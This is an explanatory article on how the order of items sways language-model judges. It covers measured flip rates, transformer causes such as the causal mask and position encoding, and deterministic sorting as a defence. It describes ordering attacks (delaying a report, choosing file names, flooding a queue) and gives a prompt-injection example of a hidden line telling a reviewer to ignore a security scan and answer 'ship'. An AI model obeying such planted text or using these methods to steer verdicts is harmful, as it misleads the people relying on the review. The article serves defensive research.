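# How input order sways language-model reviewers, and how deterministic sorting limits ordering attacks

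## Model reviewers, item order and the ordering attack

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called the prompt. Organisations use these models to assess work as well as to write it, for example to pick the better of two answers, grade an essay or look for faults in a code change. Researchers call this kind of assessment "LLM-as-a-judge". A model reviewer is any language model that reads one or more items and returns a verdict, a score, a ranking or a list of problems. An item is one unit of what the reviewer reads, such as a candidate answer, a report, a file or the output of a software tool.

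When a model reviewer reads several items at once, the order of the items can change its verdict, even if the order means nothing. Anyone who can influence the order therefore has some influence over the verdict without changing the content. An attempt to use that influence is an ordering attack.

### From separate items to one prompt

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function, R = P_θ(X_n, C), where X_n = {x_1, …, x_n} is the set of items, C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples), θ is the model's learned weights and R is the result. Judging one item is pointwise and yields an absolute score, judging two is pairwise, and judging more than two is listwise and yields a ranking. A set has no order, but a language model receives its input as a sequence, so software has to choose the order of the items.

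That software usually works from a template. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reproduce an early one with slots for a question and two responses. A script copies each text into its slot, with lines marking where each response starts and ends. The grading instructions follow, including one to make sure that the order of the responses does not affect the judgment. If the script swaps the two responses, the text of each stays the same but the prompt becomes a different string.

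Suppose a company gives a model reviewer four reports and asks whether to release a new version of its software. The reviewer has to answer "ship" or "hold".

| Place in the prompt | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security: one unrepaired flaw in the login page | Tests: all 1,200 automated tests pass |
| 2 | Tests: all 1,200 automated tests pass | Speed: pages load 20% faster |
| 3 | Speed: pages load 20% faster | Support: customers want the new features |
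| 4 | Support: customers want the new features | Security: one unrepaired flaw in the login page |

Both prompts contain the same reports, word for word. The reports do not refer to one another, and their order reflects only when they arrived, so a reviewer that answers "hold" to one prompt and "ship" to the other has responded to arrival order alone. Which order produces "hold" depends on the model, since some models give more weight to earlier reports and others to later ones. Four reports allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and ten allow 3,628,800, too many to try them all.

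### Position bias, order sensitivity and steering

Order sensitivity, the broadest term in use, covers any dependence of the output on the order of items when that order carries no meaning. It doesn't apply to a log of events, where the sequence is part of the evidence. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini that a son builds Lego castles from instructions and a daughter designs Lego gardens, then asked which child is smarter. The model chose whichever child was listed as option (a). The example illustrates the term but proves little, because it used one trial per order and a model's answers can also vary from run to run. The opposite property, order invariance, means that the output, or its distribution over many runs, is the same under every order.

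Position bias is a narrower term, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines as a tendency to favour certain positions over others. Favouring items near the start is a primacy effect, and favouring items near the end is a recency effect. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) illustrate recency with two solutions to the problem of summing the numbers from 1 to 100. One gives only the answer, 5050, and the other also shows the working. In both orders, the judge picks the solution that comes second. For longer lists, they count a preference for the first item as primacy and a preference for any later item as recency, so in a list of four their "recency" can mean favouring the second item.

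Wang and colleagues measured order effects in both directions. They had two OpenAI models compare answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with answers from ChatGPT on 80 questions. With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second, a primacy effect of 27.5 percentage points. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna won 2.5% when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, a recency effect of 80 points. An attacker who had learned from testing on GPT-4 to put an answer first would have done badly with ChatGPT.

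The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the order changes. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) defines it for pairs as (1/N) Σ 1[c_AB ≠ c_BA], where c_AB and c_BA are the answers the judge selects when A or B comes first, and the bracket counts 1 when the two differ. In that paper, the small open model Qwen3-4B changed its choice on 168 of 534 pairs (31.5%). Rates vary widely. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 flips in 1,850 pairs, about 5%, for JEV, a commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no written reasoning.

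A flip rate does not show which slot a reviewer favours. If 20 of 100 verdicts flip, with 10 favouring the first slot and 10 the second, the reviewer is sensitive to order but has no overall position bias. In the ChatGPT case above, by contrast, 66 of the 80 verdicts conflicted, and the win counts imply that at least 64 of those 66 favoured the second slot.

The figure also has to exclude changes due to chance, because many models choose their words partly at random and may give different verdicts on an identical prompt. Shaik and colleagues removed that randomness and checked the result on 100 pairs. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Repeatable verdicts don't show that a reviewer is unaffected by order, since one that always chose the first slot would also give the same verdict every time. *Reliability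 without Validity* (2026) reports a similar case in Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest repeatability of all its judges, 0.992, but also one of the larger position biases, 0.192. Readers who compare papers should check how each one defines "flip rate", because *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term for disagreement among repeated trials rather than for changes after a swap.

Steering means moving the verdict toward an outcome the attacker chose beforehand. Moafi and Vashagh (2026), whose *ChronosAttack* delays genuine tool results, insist on measuring it separately from order sensitivity. If the release reviewer answers "ship" in 6 of 30 runs under the usual order and in 21 of 30 under the attacker's order, the steering effect is 21/30 − 6/30 = 50 percentage points. Suppose instead that the reviewer can answer "ship", "hold" or "ask for more tests". If reordering switches the verdict between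 the last two but never produces "ship", the flip rate may be high, but an attacker who wants the release approved gains nothing.

The 2023 percentages come from models that are long out of date. Position bias "has almost disappeared" from the 2026 language-model judges tested in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), although eight typed decision models, the class that includes JEV, still showed it. Order also still affected language models on a harder task. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell an original machine-learning research design from a copy with a planted flaw, and they often picked the original in one order but not in the other. Opus 4.6, a capable model, showed one of the most visible effects. A low flip rate on everyday comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer will be consistent on difficult ones.

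### What an ordering attacker wants and can influence

The attacker in an ordering attack wants a particular verdict, such as approval of a release, a win for their own submission or a low rank for a rival's. They may settle for a change of emphasis, such as a list of problems that mentions a login flaw last or leaves it out. A saboteur who only wants to make the reviewer unreliable doesn't need to steer it towards a particular verdict, because any change in the verdict serves that aim.

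The attacker cannot change other people's items, the reviewer's instructions or the model's weights. Someone with those powers would have more direct ways to get the verdict they want. The attacker can still try to manipulate whatever the surrounding software uses, deliberately or by accident, to order the items.

| What the attacker influences | How it moves an item |
|---|---|
| Arrival time | Software that adds each result as it finishes puts the slowest last. A contractor who runs the security scan on an overloaded machine delays that report. |
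| File or item name | Software that reads a folder alphabetically puts "a-summary" ahead of "security". |
| Submission time | A queue that keeps the order of receipt gives the earliest sender the first place, and a newest-first queue gives it to the latest. |
| Retrieval rank | A search step lists documents by estimated relevance. An author who repeats the likely search terms moves up the list. |
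| Number of submissions | Extra items push others further down, and they raise the chance that one of the sender's own lands in a favoured place. |

In the last row, if a random draw fills one favoured place among eight items, someone with a single item gets it with probability 1/8, or 12.5%. If they send two more, they hold three of ten items, and the probability rises to 30%. A pure ordering attack changes only the order of the items the reviewer reads. Sending extra items also changes the set, so it fits the definition only loosely. The same is true of a document written to rank highly, if the author has to reword it.

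An attacker must be able to influence the order of the items and must know, or be able to find out by trial, which order helps. The reviewer's verdict on those items must also depend on their order. The attack is most likely to work when the decision is close. Wang and colleagues found that swapping two answers often overturned GPT-4's verdict when its scores for them were within a point of each other, but seldom did when the scores differed by three points or more. Moving the security report is unlikely to get a release with a dozen serious flaws approved.

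Attacks that change only the order of data have a precedent in model training. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) attacked stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights a small batch of examples at a time. They fed an image classifier the same genuine batches in a hostile order, and its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test fell from about 91% to about 78%. They note that an attacker could sit in places such as the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the code that samples or preloads data, and that different parties may control these parts. Different parties may also control the parts of a review pipeline. Unlike the training attack, an ordering attack on a reviewer affects the verdict at hand and leaves the model unchanged.

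### Why content checks find nothing altered

Prompt injection is better known than the ordering attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year in a row. In a typical injection, the attack is in the text itself. The support report in the release example might contain a hidden sentence telling the reviewer to ignore the security scan and answer "ship". A filter may miss that sentence but could detect it, and removing it ends the attack.

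Injection attackers and ordering attackers treat order in opposite ways. Al Masoud and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver, an injection attack that uses optimisation to compose a string and plants it in one candidate answer. Its designers could not choose where that answer would appear, so they added a term to the optimisation that makes the string work in any position. An ordering attacker relies on position alone, without planting a string.

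Moafi and Vashagh point out that checks on content therefore pass. A common check compares hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from a file's exact bytes. The four release reports have the same hashes in order A and order B. A scan for suspicious instructions finds none, and a person who reads each report finds it accurate. A hash of the whole assembled prompt would differ between the two orders, but that difference exposes tampering only if someone has recorded the intended order. Many systems have no such record because nobody ever chose an order.

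### How the research literature names and files the problem

A "salience attack" manipulates what stands out to the reviewer. Reordering is one way to do this, and headings or repetition could also work. Research papers mostly use the terms "position bias" and "order sensitivity", which describe properties of a model, whereas "attack" describes something a person does with them. This wording affects what gets studied. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) criticizes researchers for acknowledging the biases of model judges as limitations but overlooking that someone could exploit them. Its own attack exploits style biases, so it does change the text.

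The April 2026 survey by Al Masoud and colleagues supports the complaint. They went through 863 works on the security of LLM judging and selected 45 for detailed review. They list nine threats, eight of which are attacks on judges, such as poisoned training data, rewritten grading rubrics, prompt injection, and disruptive symbols like emojis. None of the nine works by order alone. They discuss positional manipulation later, among the open problems, and warn that attackers may place their responses in positions that raise the chance of selection. They mention swapping the order of responses as an existing remedy, but they consider the problem unsolved and call for evaluation methods that do not depend on position.

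The gap in the catalogue reflects the state of the literature in spring 2026 more than the size of the danger. The survey team favoured leading journals and conferences, and admitted preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, which works against new topics. Moafi and Vashagh's paper on *ChronosAttack* dates from September, five months after the survey.

### Deterministic sorting

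The most direct countermeasure to this threat is deterministic sorting, in which the software waits until it has all the items and then arranges them by a fixed rule before it builds the prompt. The rule uses a sort key, a value attached to each item, such as its name, an assigned number or a hash of its content. A given set of items then always has the same order, called the canonical order. If the software sorts the four release reports alphabetically by title, they always appear as security, speed, support, tests, so orders A and B produce the same prompt. An attacker who can only delay a report can no longer affect what the reviewer reads, but one who can choose a report's title may still do so, so the defence also depends on the choice of sort key.

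## Why position changes the weight of an item inside a transformer

Language models such as Claude, GPT-4 and Llama are transformers, a type of neural network. Two parts of the transformer's design, the causal mask and the position encoding, make its calculations depend on where each word stands in the prompt. Without them, the model would treat the prompt as an unordered collection of words.

### Attention, the causal mask and position encoding

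A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Within each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. The model computes a score z_ij for the relevance of token j to token i, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights:

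A_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_k exp(z_ik)

The weights for token i add up to 1, and its output is the weighted average of the tokens' vectors after a learned transformation is applied to each vector. With two tokens and scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A low score makes a weight small but never exactly zero.

The causal mask limits this average to token i and the tokens before it. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and the mask keeps that token out of the calculation. In a prompt with four reports, the vectors for the fourth report can include information from the other three, but the vectors for the first contain nothing about the rest. Only the last position can access the whole prompt, and the model computes the next token from there. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), the mask seemed inconsequential for a long time, and specialists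 in graph neural networks were the first to notice the position bias it creates.

The position encoding gives the model information about distance. One type, the decay mask, subtracts m × (i − j) from each score, where i − j is the distance between the two tokens and m sets the strength. If m is 0.8, each extra step of distance multiplies a token's weight by about 0.45 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the Qwen models use, rotates the vectors behind each score by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

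### A calculation with four items

The mask alone can favour early items. Suppose, for example, that each of four items is a single token, all relevance scores are equal, and the model has two layers and no position encoding. In the first layer, position 1 has access only to item 1. Position 2 gives items 1 and 2 a weight of 1/2 each, position 3 gives the first three items 1/3 each, and position 4 gives all four items 1/4 each, so the last position treats the items equally after one layer.

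In the second layer, the last position averages the four outputs of the first layer, which are mixtures of the items. Item 1 is in all four outputs, while item 4 is in only one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
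| Layer 2, position 4 (average of the rows above) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

For n items, the final weight on item j is (1/n) × Σ 1/t, with t running from j to n:

- Item 1: 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.52
- Item 2: 1/4 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.27
- Item 3: 1/4 × (1/3 + 1/4) = 0.15
- Item 4: 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.06

If the items were the four release reports, the security report would have a weight of 0.52 in order A and 0.06 in order B. A third layer would raise the first item's weight to 0.72 and cut the last item's to less than 0.02.

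*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the exact weights for any number of layers. For a long prompt and H layers, the density of influence at a point x, measured as a fraction of the prompt's length, is (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!. With one layer, the density is the same at every position. With two, it is 4.6 for a token 1% of the way into the prompt and 0.11 for one 90% of the way in.

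These weights don't predict how a real reviewer would weigh the reports, because real attention scores depend on content. A relevant report near the end can outweigh an irrelevant one near the start. The example also omits position encoding, training and the residual connections that carry each token's own vector from layer to layer. Real reports are hundreds of tokens long, and a prompt usually opens with instructions, so its first token seldom belongs to the first report.

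### The analysis by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the same tendency holds when the scores depend on content. They treat the mask as a graph, with an arrow from each token to every token that can draw on it, and add up the influence along all paths through the layers. Early tokens have more paths to the end, and content cannot remove any of these paths because softmax never reduces a weight to zero. After t layers, the share of influence from any token j after the first is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. As layers are added, that share shrinks towards zero and the first token's share approaches 1. Restricting each token to a limited window of earlier tokens slows this convergence but does not change the limit.

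Position encoding counteracts the bias towards early tokens. In a single layer, a decay mask favours the nearest tokens. Over many layers, the growing number of paths from early tokens counters this preference, and the most influential token is about t/(e^m − 1) places back, where t is the number of layers and m is the decay strength. With m = 0.8, the peak is about 8 tokens back after 10 layers and about 33 back after 40. A stronger decay moves the peak towards the end of the prompt, and more layers move it towards the start. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect.

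To test this, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to read eight labelled items followed by a query, and to give the label of the item that matched the query. The matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training, so the training data did not favour any position. The researchers then tested the networks on sequences with identical items at two positions, and compared accuracy when the correct label was at one position or the other. Over five runs with 10,000 sequences per test set, deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly under every encoding. The decay mask and RoPE both reduced this preference, but the decay mask reduced it much more.

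They then trained two-layer networks on data in which the answer was always at the first or last position. With position encoding, the networks did well at both ends and poorly in the middle. With the causal mask alone, they learned to favour only the start. The weak middle did not appear when the training data favoured no position, or only one. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* introduced the work as the discovery of a "root cause", but later names training data as another cause, which the second experiment supports.

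### Why the end of the prompt also counts

The theorem implies that a very deep model's output should depend almost entirely on the first token. Real models don't behave that way, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) traces the discrepancy to residual connections. In a real transformer, each layer adds its attention output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the last token keeps some of its own information at every layer.

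The effect is visible in the four-item example. If each layer keeps half of the existing vector and takes the other half from attention, the final weights become 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. The last item now has the most influence, followed by the first, and the two middle items have the least. Item 4's weight is 1/4 (both layers keep the vector) + 1/2 × 1/4 (one layer mixes) + 1/4 × 0.06 (both mix), or 0.39.

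Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated the actual balance in each layer of ten open models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They compared the resulting curves with measured influence, which is how much the probability of the predicted next token responds to a small change in each input token. The average mismatch across 30 combinations of model and text collection was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. It was 0.62 without residual connections and 0.60 with the half-and-half mix, so the equal split in the example doesn't describe deep models well. They also strengthened or weakened attention in six models, and their theory correctly predicted the direction of change in all 24 comparisons.

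Chowdhury found the same U-shaped curve in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Removing RoPE barely changed the curve, and Chowdhury concludes that adjusting position encodings to fix the weak middle doesn't address the cause. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because random vectors stay random when rotated, so RoPE can't matter until training has given the vectors some structure. Herasimchyk and colleagues treat position encoding as a real source of bias towards recent tokens in trained models.

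Training didn't remove the U shape in Chowdhury's test, and the ratio between the curve's highest and lowest points rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also produced sharp spikes of influence where one document ended and the next began, which suggests that boundaries between reports matter as well as the reports' distance from the ends of the prompt. The strong end of the curve is at the last tokens of the whole prompt, so if the grading instructions follow the reports, the instructions get some of that advantage instead of the last report.

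### Attention sinks and the weak middle

Researchers had observed both ends of this curve before they had a theory of it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Xiao and colleagues found that the first token sometimes receives 20–50% of all attention, even if it is only a marker with no meaning, and they called such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so attention has to go somewhere even when no other token is relevant. The first token is always available, and training makes it the default. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that the strength of the sink depends on context length, the number of layers and how developers pack training texts together.

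Later work has not settled whether sinks affect a model's answers. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews research that traces them to extremely large values in a few dimensions of the vectors. Some researchers regard the sink as a way for a layer to do nothing, while recent analysis suggests that it holds information about the whole input and influences the output. Either way, a sink is different from a primacy effect among items. It is usually an opening marker or part of the instructions, which stays in place when someone reorders the reports, so heavy attention to the first token is not evidence that the first report counts for more.

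Models' weaker use of material in the middle of a prompt is more closely related to reviewing. Chowdhury credits Liu and colleagues (2023) with documenting this weakness by moving the relevant document to different places in a long prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude models of that time answered best when the document was near the beginning or the end. Chowdhury also describes work by Hsieh and colleagues (2024), who subtracted the purely positional part of the attention weights and found that the models made better use of the middle. Because changing the attention changed the performance, this is better evidence of a causal link than a similarity between the attention and performance curves.

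The pattern also depends on how much of the model's context window, the maximum length it can take, is filled. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) found in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* that the weak middle was most pronounced when the input filled up to half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning faded, and models did better the closer the information was to the end. The same reviewer could therefore favour both ends of a short set of reports but mainly the end of a very long one.

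### Why models favour different positions

Training gives models with similar designs different position biases. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models to recall lists and linked the recency effect to training tasks that often require recent information. To find the source of the primacy effect, they compared two other designs on the same task. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, was about equally likely to start its recall at any point in the list. Reading in one direction therefore seems to produce primacy even without a transformer's attention. *Beyond Semantics* also reports position effects in state-space models, an alternative to attention, with retrieval weakest in the middle of the prompt.

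Trained models vary widely in which position they favour. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) found that position bias depended more on the model than on the language of the text, and that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct favoured late positions. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), five models picked the funniest of ten cards. DeepSeek chose the third card unusually often, Grok favoured the last, and Claude mildly preferred early ones. DeepSeek's preference for the third card matches neither end of the U-shaped curve, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

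The effect of order also depends on the task. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when the options were poor. In *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), swapping a correct and a conflicting text shifted the judgments of models that also process images or sound by between −11.4 and +55.6 percentage points, depending on the model and test. In the same study, putting 64 or 256 meaningless tokens between an image and a text that contradicted it increased the order effect in five combinations of model and test and reduced it in another. If models simply discounted distant evidence at a fixed rate, extra distance should have a more uniform effect.

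Models that write out their reasoning before they answer tend to be less sensitive to order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found less position bias in these models on questions about several documents. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that reasoning models' results varied less when conflicting evidence was reordered, with o3-mini the most stable. One plausible reason is that these models restate the evidence close to the answer, so the answer depends less on where the evidence appeared in the prompt.

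### The place of the question and the timing of the judgment

A reviewer's question can come before or after the evidence, and *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) tests both orders to keep position effects out of its results. The causal mask makes the two orders different calculations. If "Is this release safe?" comes first, the model can process every report in light of the question. If it comes last, the vectors for the reports contain no information about what the reviewer has to decide, so the final positions have to extract what is relevant. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved worked examples, system instructions and the user's message within the prompt, and both predictions and accuracy changed sharply. An operator can therefore alter a reviewer's position bias by editing the template, even if the reports stay in the same order.

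The effect of order on people also depends on when they give their judgment. In Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), 159 people read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence in a criminal case. Those who gave a judgment after every piece showed a recency effect, putting the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who gave a judgment only after each complete set showed no significant order effect.

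In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (ICLR 2026), Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths asked whether timing affects language models in the same way as people. They found that many models had the opposite biases to people, and that newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors. Results from human jurors are therefore a poor guide to when a model reviewer should give its verdict.

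Bessis, Wills and colleagues (*Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, 2026) found a different trend between generations. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, reversed the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence, and in half of the conditions asked for a provisional rating between the two parts. GPT-4o showed robust order effects, and GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker ones. The provisional rating also affected GPT-4o's final rating, though not in the way it affects people's. A provisional rating becomes part of the text the model processes next, so asking for one changes the input as well as the timing. Prompts calling for legal expertise or careful deliberation did not reliably remove the effects.

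Delaying the verdict can also make order matter more. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 extract evidence from two answers in one call, then choose between the answers in a second call using only that evidence. Across the study's 24,000 judgments, this raised inconsistency between the two orders by 8 to 10 percentage points compared with a structured judgment in one call, and lowered agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 points. The extracted evidence left out information that the final decision needed.

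### Signs of a flip before the verdict

In October 2026, Shaik and colleagues showed that a model's internal state just before its verdict can indicate whether that verdict depends on order. They tested three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark with known correct choices. Each model saw a pair in one order, wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score, and then gave its choice. Just before the choice, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers in its internal vectors. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that adds up those numbers with learned weights, to predict whether swapping the answers would change the choice. The probe's inputs included nothing from the swapped run, which the researchers used only to label each pair as flipping or stable.

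AUROC here is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen flipping pair as riskier than a randomly chosen stable one. Chance is 0.5. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B. This was 0.062 to 0.113 higher than the AUROC of a classifier that used the model's choice, the scores behind its verdict, its stated confidence and the lengths of the answers. Without further training, the probes scored 0.685 to 0.853 on 1,802 comparisons from another test, MT-Bench.

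Depending on the model, the original verdicts agreed with the reference on 60–69% of stable pairs and 47–51% of flipping pairs. When a verdict flips, one order gives the right answer and the other the wrong one, so accuracy across both orders is exactly 50%. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that swapping makes a judge less accurate. The figure for stable pairs is more informative, because it means that 31–40% of the verdicts that stayed the same after a swap were wrong.

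A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a coming flip, but not that the model uses this information or that the information causes the flip. All four models were small, and the Qwen3 models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The method also needs access to activations, which providers of closed models don't normally give their customers.

### What the analysis can establish about a deployed reviewer

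The theory and the small experiments give good reason to expect some order sensitivity in any reviewer with a causal mask, unless its designers have altered the attention to remove order. Telling the reviewer to ignore order doesn't change the mask or the position encoding. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, when models were told to trust the image over a conflicting description, the order effect was between 89% and 145% of its original size, so it sometimes grew.

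The same analysis cannot show the size or direction of the bias in a particular product. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence on the next token and left the connection to task performance for future work. A report can strongly influence the next word without changing the reviewer's verdict from "hold" to "ship". *Fragile Preferences* treats a preference among options as separate from the positional effects of attention, and a reviewer may have both.

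The release reviewer's operator could not tell from the number of layers and the type of position encoding whether the security report carries more weight when it comes first or fourth. The operator would have to run the reviewer with its actual prompt on both orders, and repeat the test whenever the model, the template or the typical length of the reports changed.

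## Experiments that change only the order of what a model judges

Researchers test a reviewer for order sensitivity by giving it the same items in at least two orders and comparing the verdicts. If there are only two answers, they swap them. For longer lists, they usually rotate the items so that each one appears once in every position.

Repeating an identical prompt shows how much of the flip rate is due to chance. If a reviewer changes its verdict on 8% of pairs after a swap and on 8% after a repeat, the swap has added nothing. If it changes only 1% after a repeat, order probably explains most of the remaining 7 percentage points. The direction of the flips is a second check, because chance alone should produce about as many flips towards the first slot as towards the second. A lopsided split is a sign that position matters, even when the reviewer is also erratic.

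### Pairwise judging in 2023 and 2024 models

Shi and colleagues carried out the most systematic early study of this kind. They tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, all from 2023 and 2024. The abstract counts more than 150,000 evaluations. The questions came from MTBench, which covers general tasks such as writing and maths, and DevBench, which covers software development. Three measures separate the possible problems:

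- **Repetition stability** is the share of runs on an identical prompt that give the most common verdict. A judge that never varies scores 1.
- **Position consistency** is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the same solution in every order. For pairs, it is 1 minus the flip rate.
- **Preference fairness** runs from −1, when every verdict flips towards the first solution, to 1, when every verdict flips towards the second. A score of 0 means that the flips are balanced or that there are none.

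To calculate preference fairness, the researchers multiply the number of flips in each direction by that direction's share of all flips, then subtract the product for the first solution from the product for the second. If 30 of 100 pairs flip, 20 towards the first solution and 10 towards the second, the raw score is 10 × 10/30 − 20 × 20/30 = −10. Raw scores for 100 pairs can range from −100 to 100, so dividing by 100 gives a scaled score of −0.10.

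Most judges were far more consistent when a prompt was repeated than when the two solutions swapped places. GPT-4o's repetition stability on MTBench was 1.00 after rounding, but it changed its verdict on 24% of pairs after a swap. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each changed 18%. Claude 3 Haiku had the worst result, on DevBench, where it was consistent on only 23% of pairs and strongly favoured the second solution, with a fairness score of 0.75. Results also differed between benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no overall preference for either position on MTBench (fairness score 0.01) but leaned towards the second solution on DevBench (0.22).

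The length of the prompt had little effect on the judges' consistency, but the difference in quality between the solutions had a large one, with judges most consistent when one solution was clearly better. Part of this result follows from how Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap. They estimated it from the judges' own win rates and counted each flipped verdict as half a win for each solution. If every verdict flipped, both solutions would have a win rate of 50% and the measured gap would be zero, however different the solutions really were. The claim that close calls are more sensitive to order therefore needs support from studies that measure difficulty in another way.

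### Pairwise judging in 2026 models

Li and colleagues provide some of that support with newer models. They swapped the order of the two answers for JEV and 17 other judges on two benchmarks. The 1,500 pairs from RewardBench cover chat, safety and reasoning, and many are easy. The 350 pairs from JudgeBench require the judge to work out which answer is correct in areas such as maths, logic and code. The table shows nine of the judges. The flip rates exclude pairs for which a judge returned an invalid reply.

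| Judge | Flips on RewardBench | Flips on JudgeBench | Changes on identical prompts | JudgeBench flips towards first / second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0 of 96 | 1 / 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0 of 96 | 6 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5 of 96 | 7 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4% | 8.7% | 2 of 96 | 14 / 16 |
| JEV | 3.7% | 11.1% | 0 of 96 | 14 / 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 12.9% | 1 of 96 | 8 / 37 |
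| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4% | 24.6% | 3 of 96 | 9 / 77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% | 0 of 96 | 83 / 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.3% | 34.7% | 0 of 96 | 27 / 94 |

Of the 15 main judges, 14 flipped more often on the harder benchmark. The exception was GPT-6 Astra, which hardly flipped on either. Three smaller specialised models did worse on the easy pairs than any of the main judges. PairRM, an older ranking model, flipped on 13% of pairs in both benchmarks. Two versions of Laya, an open decision model, flipped on 58% to 80% of pairs, and their accuracy was close to chance.

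Repeats matter most for judges with low flip rates. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict on all 96 repeated prompts, so chance can't explain its 28.3% flip rate. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on about 5% of repeats, as often as it did after a swap. That comparison is rough because the repeats covered only 48 examples, a third of which contained a single answer. The direction of the flips is more informative. On RewardBench, 52 of GPT-5.4's flips went towards the first answer and 17 towards the second, which is too lopsided for chance. On JudgeBench, the split was 7 to 11, which chance could easily produce.

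The preferred position also changed with the task. Qwen3 32B's flips favoured the first answer on RewardBench, by 80 to 44, and the second on JudgeBench, by 94 to 27. Gemini 3 Flash slightly preferred the first answer on RewardBench and strongly preferred the second on JudgeBench. This fits the finding in *Fragile Preferences* that the favoured position depends on how good the options are. An operator who measures a reviewer's preferred position on easy cases can't assume it will be the same on hard ones.

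A single accuracy score can hide a model's sensitivity to order. GPT-4.1 mini was right on 64.0% of JudgeBench pairs in the original order, but it was right in both orders on only 52.3%. The results also depend on how invalid replies are counted. Qwen3.6 27B flipped its verdict on 8.0% of JudgeBench pairs with two valid replies, but the figure rises to 30.9% if invalid replies count as flips.

### Lists of three or four

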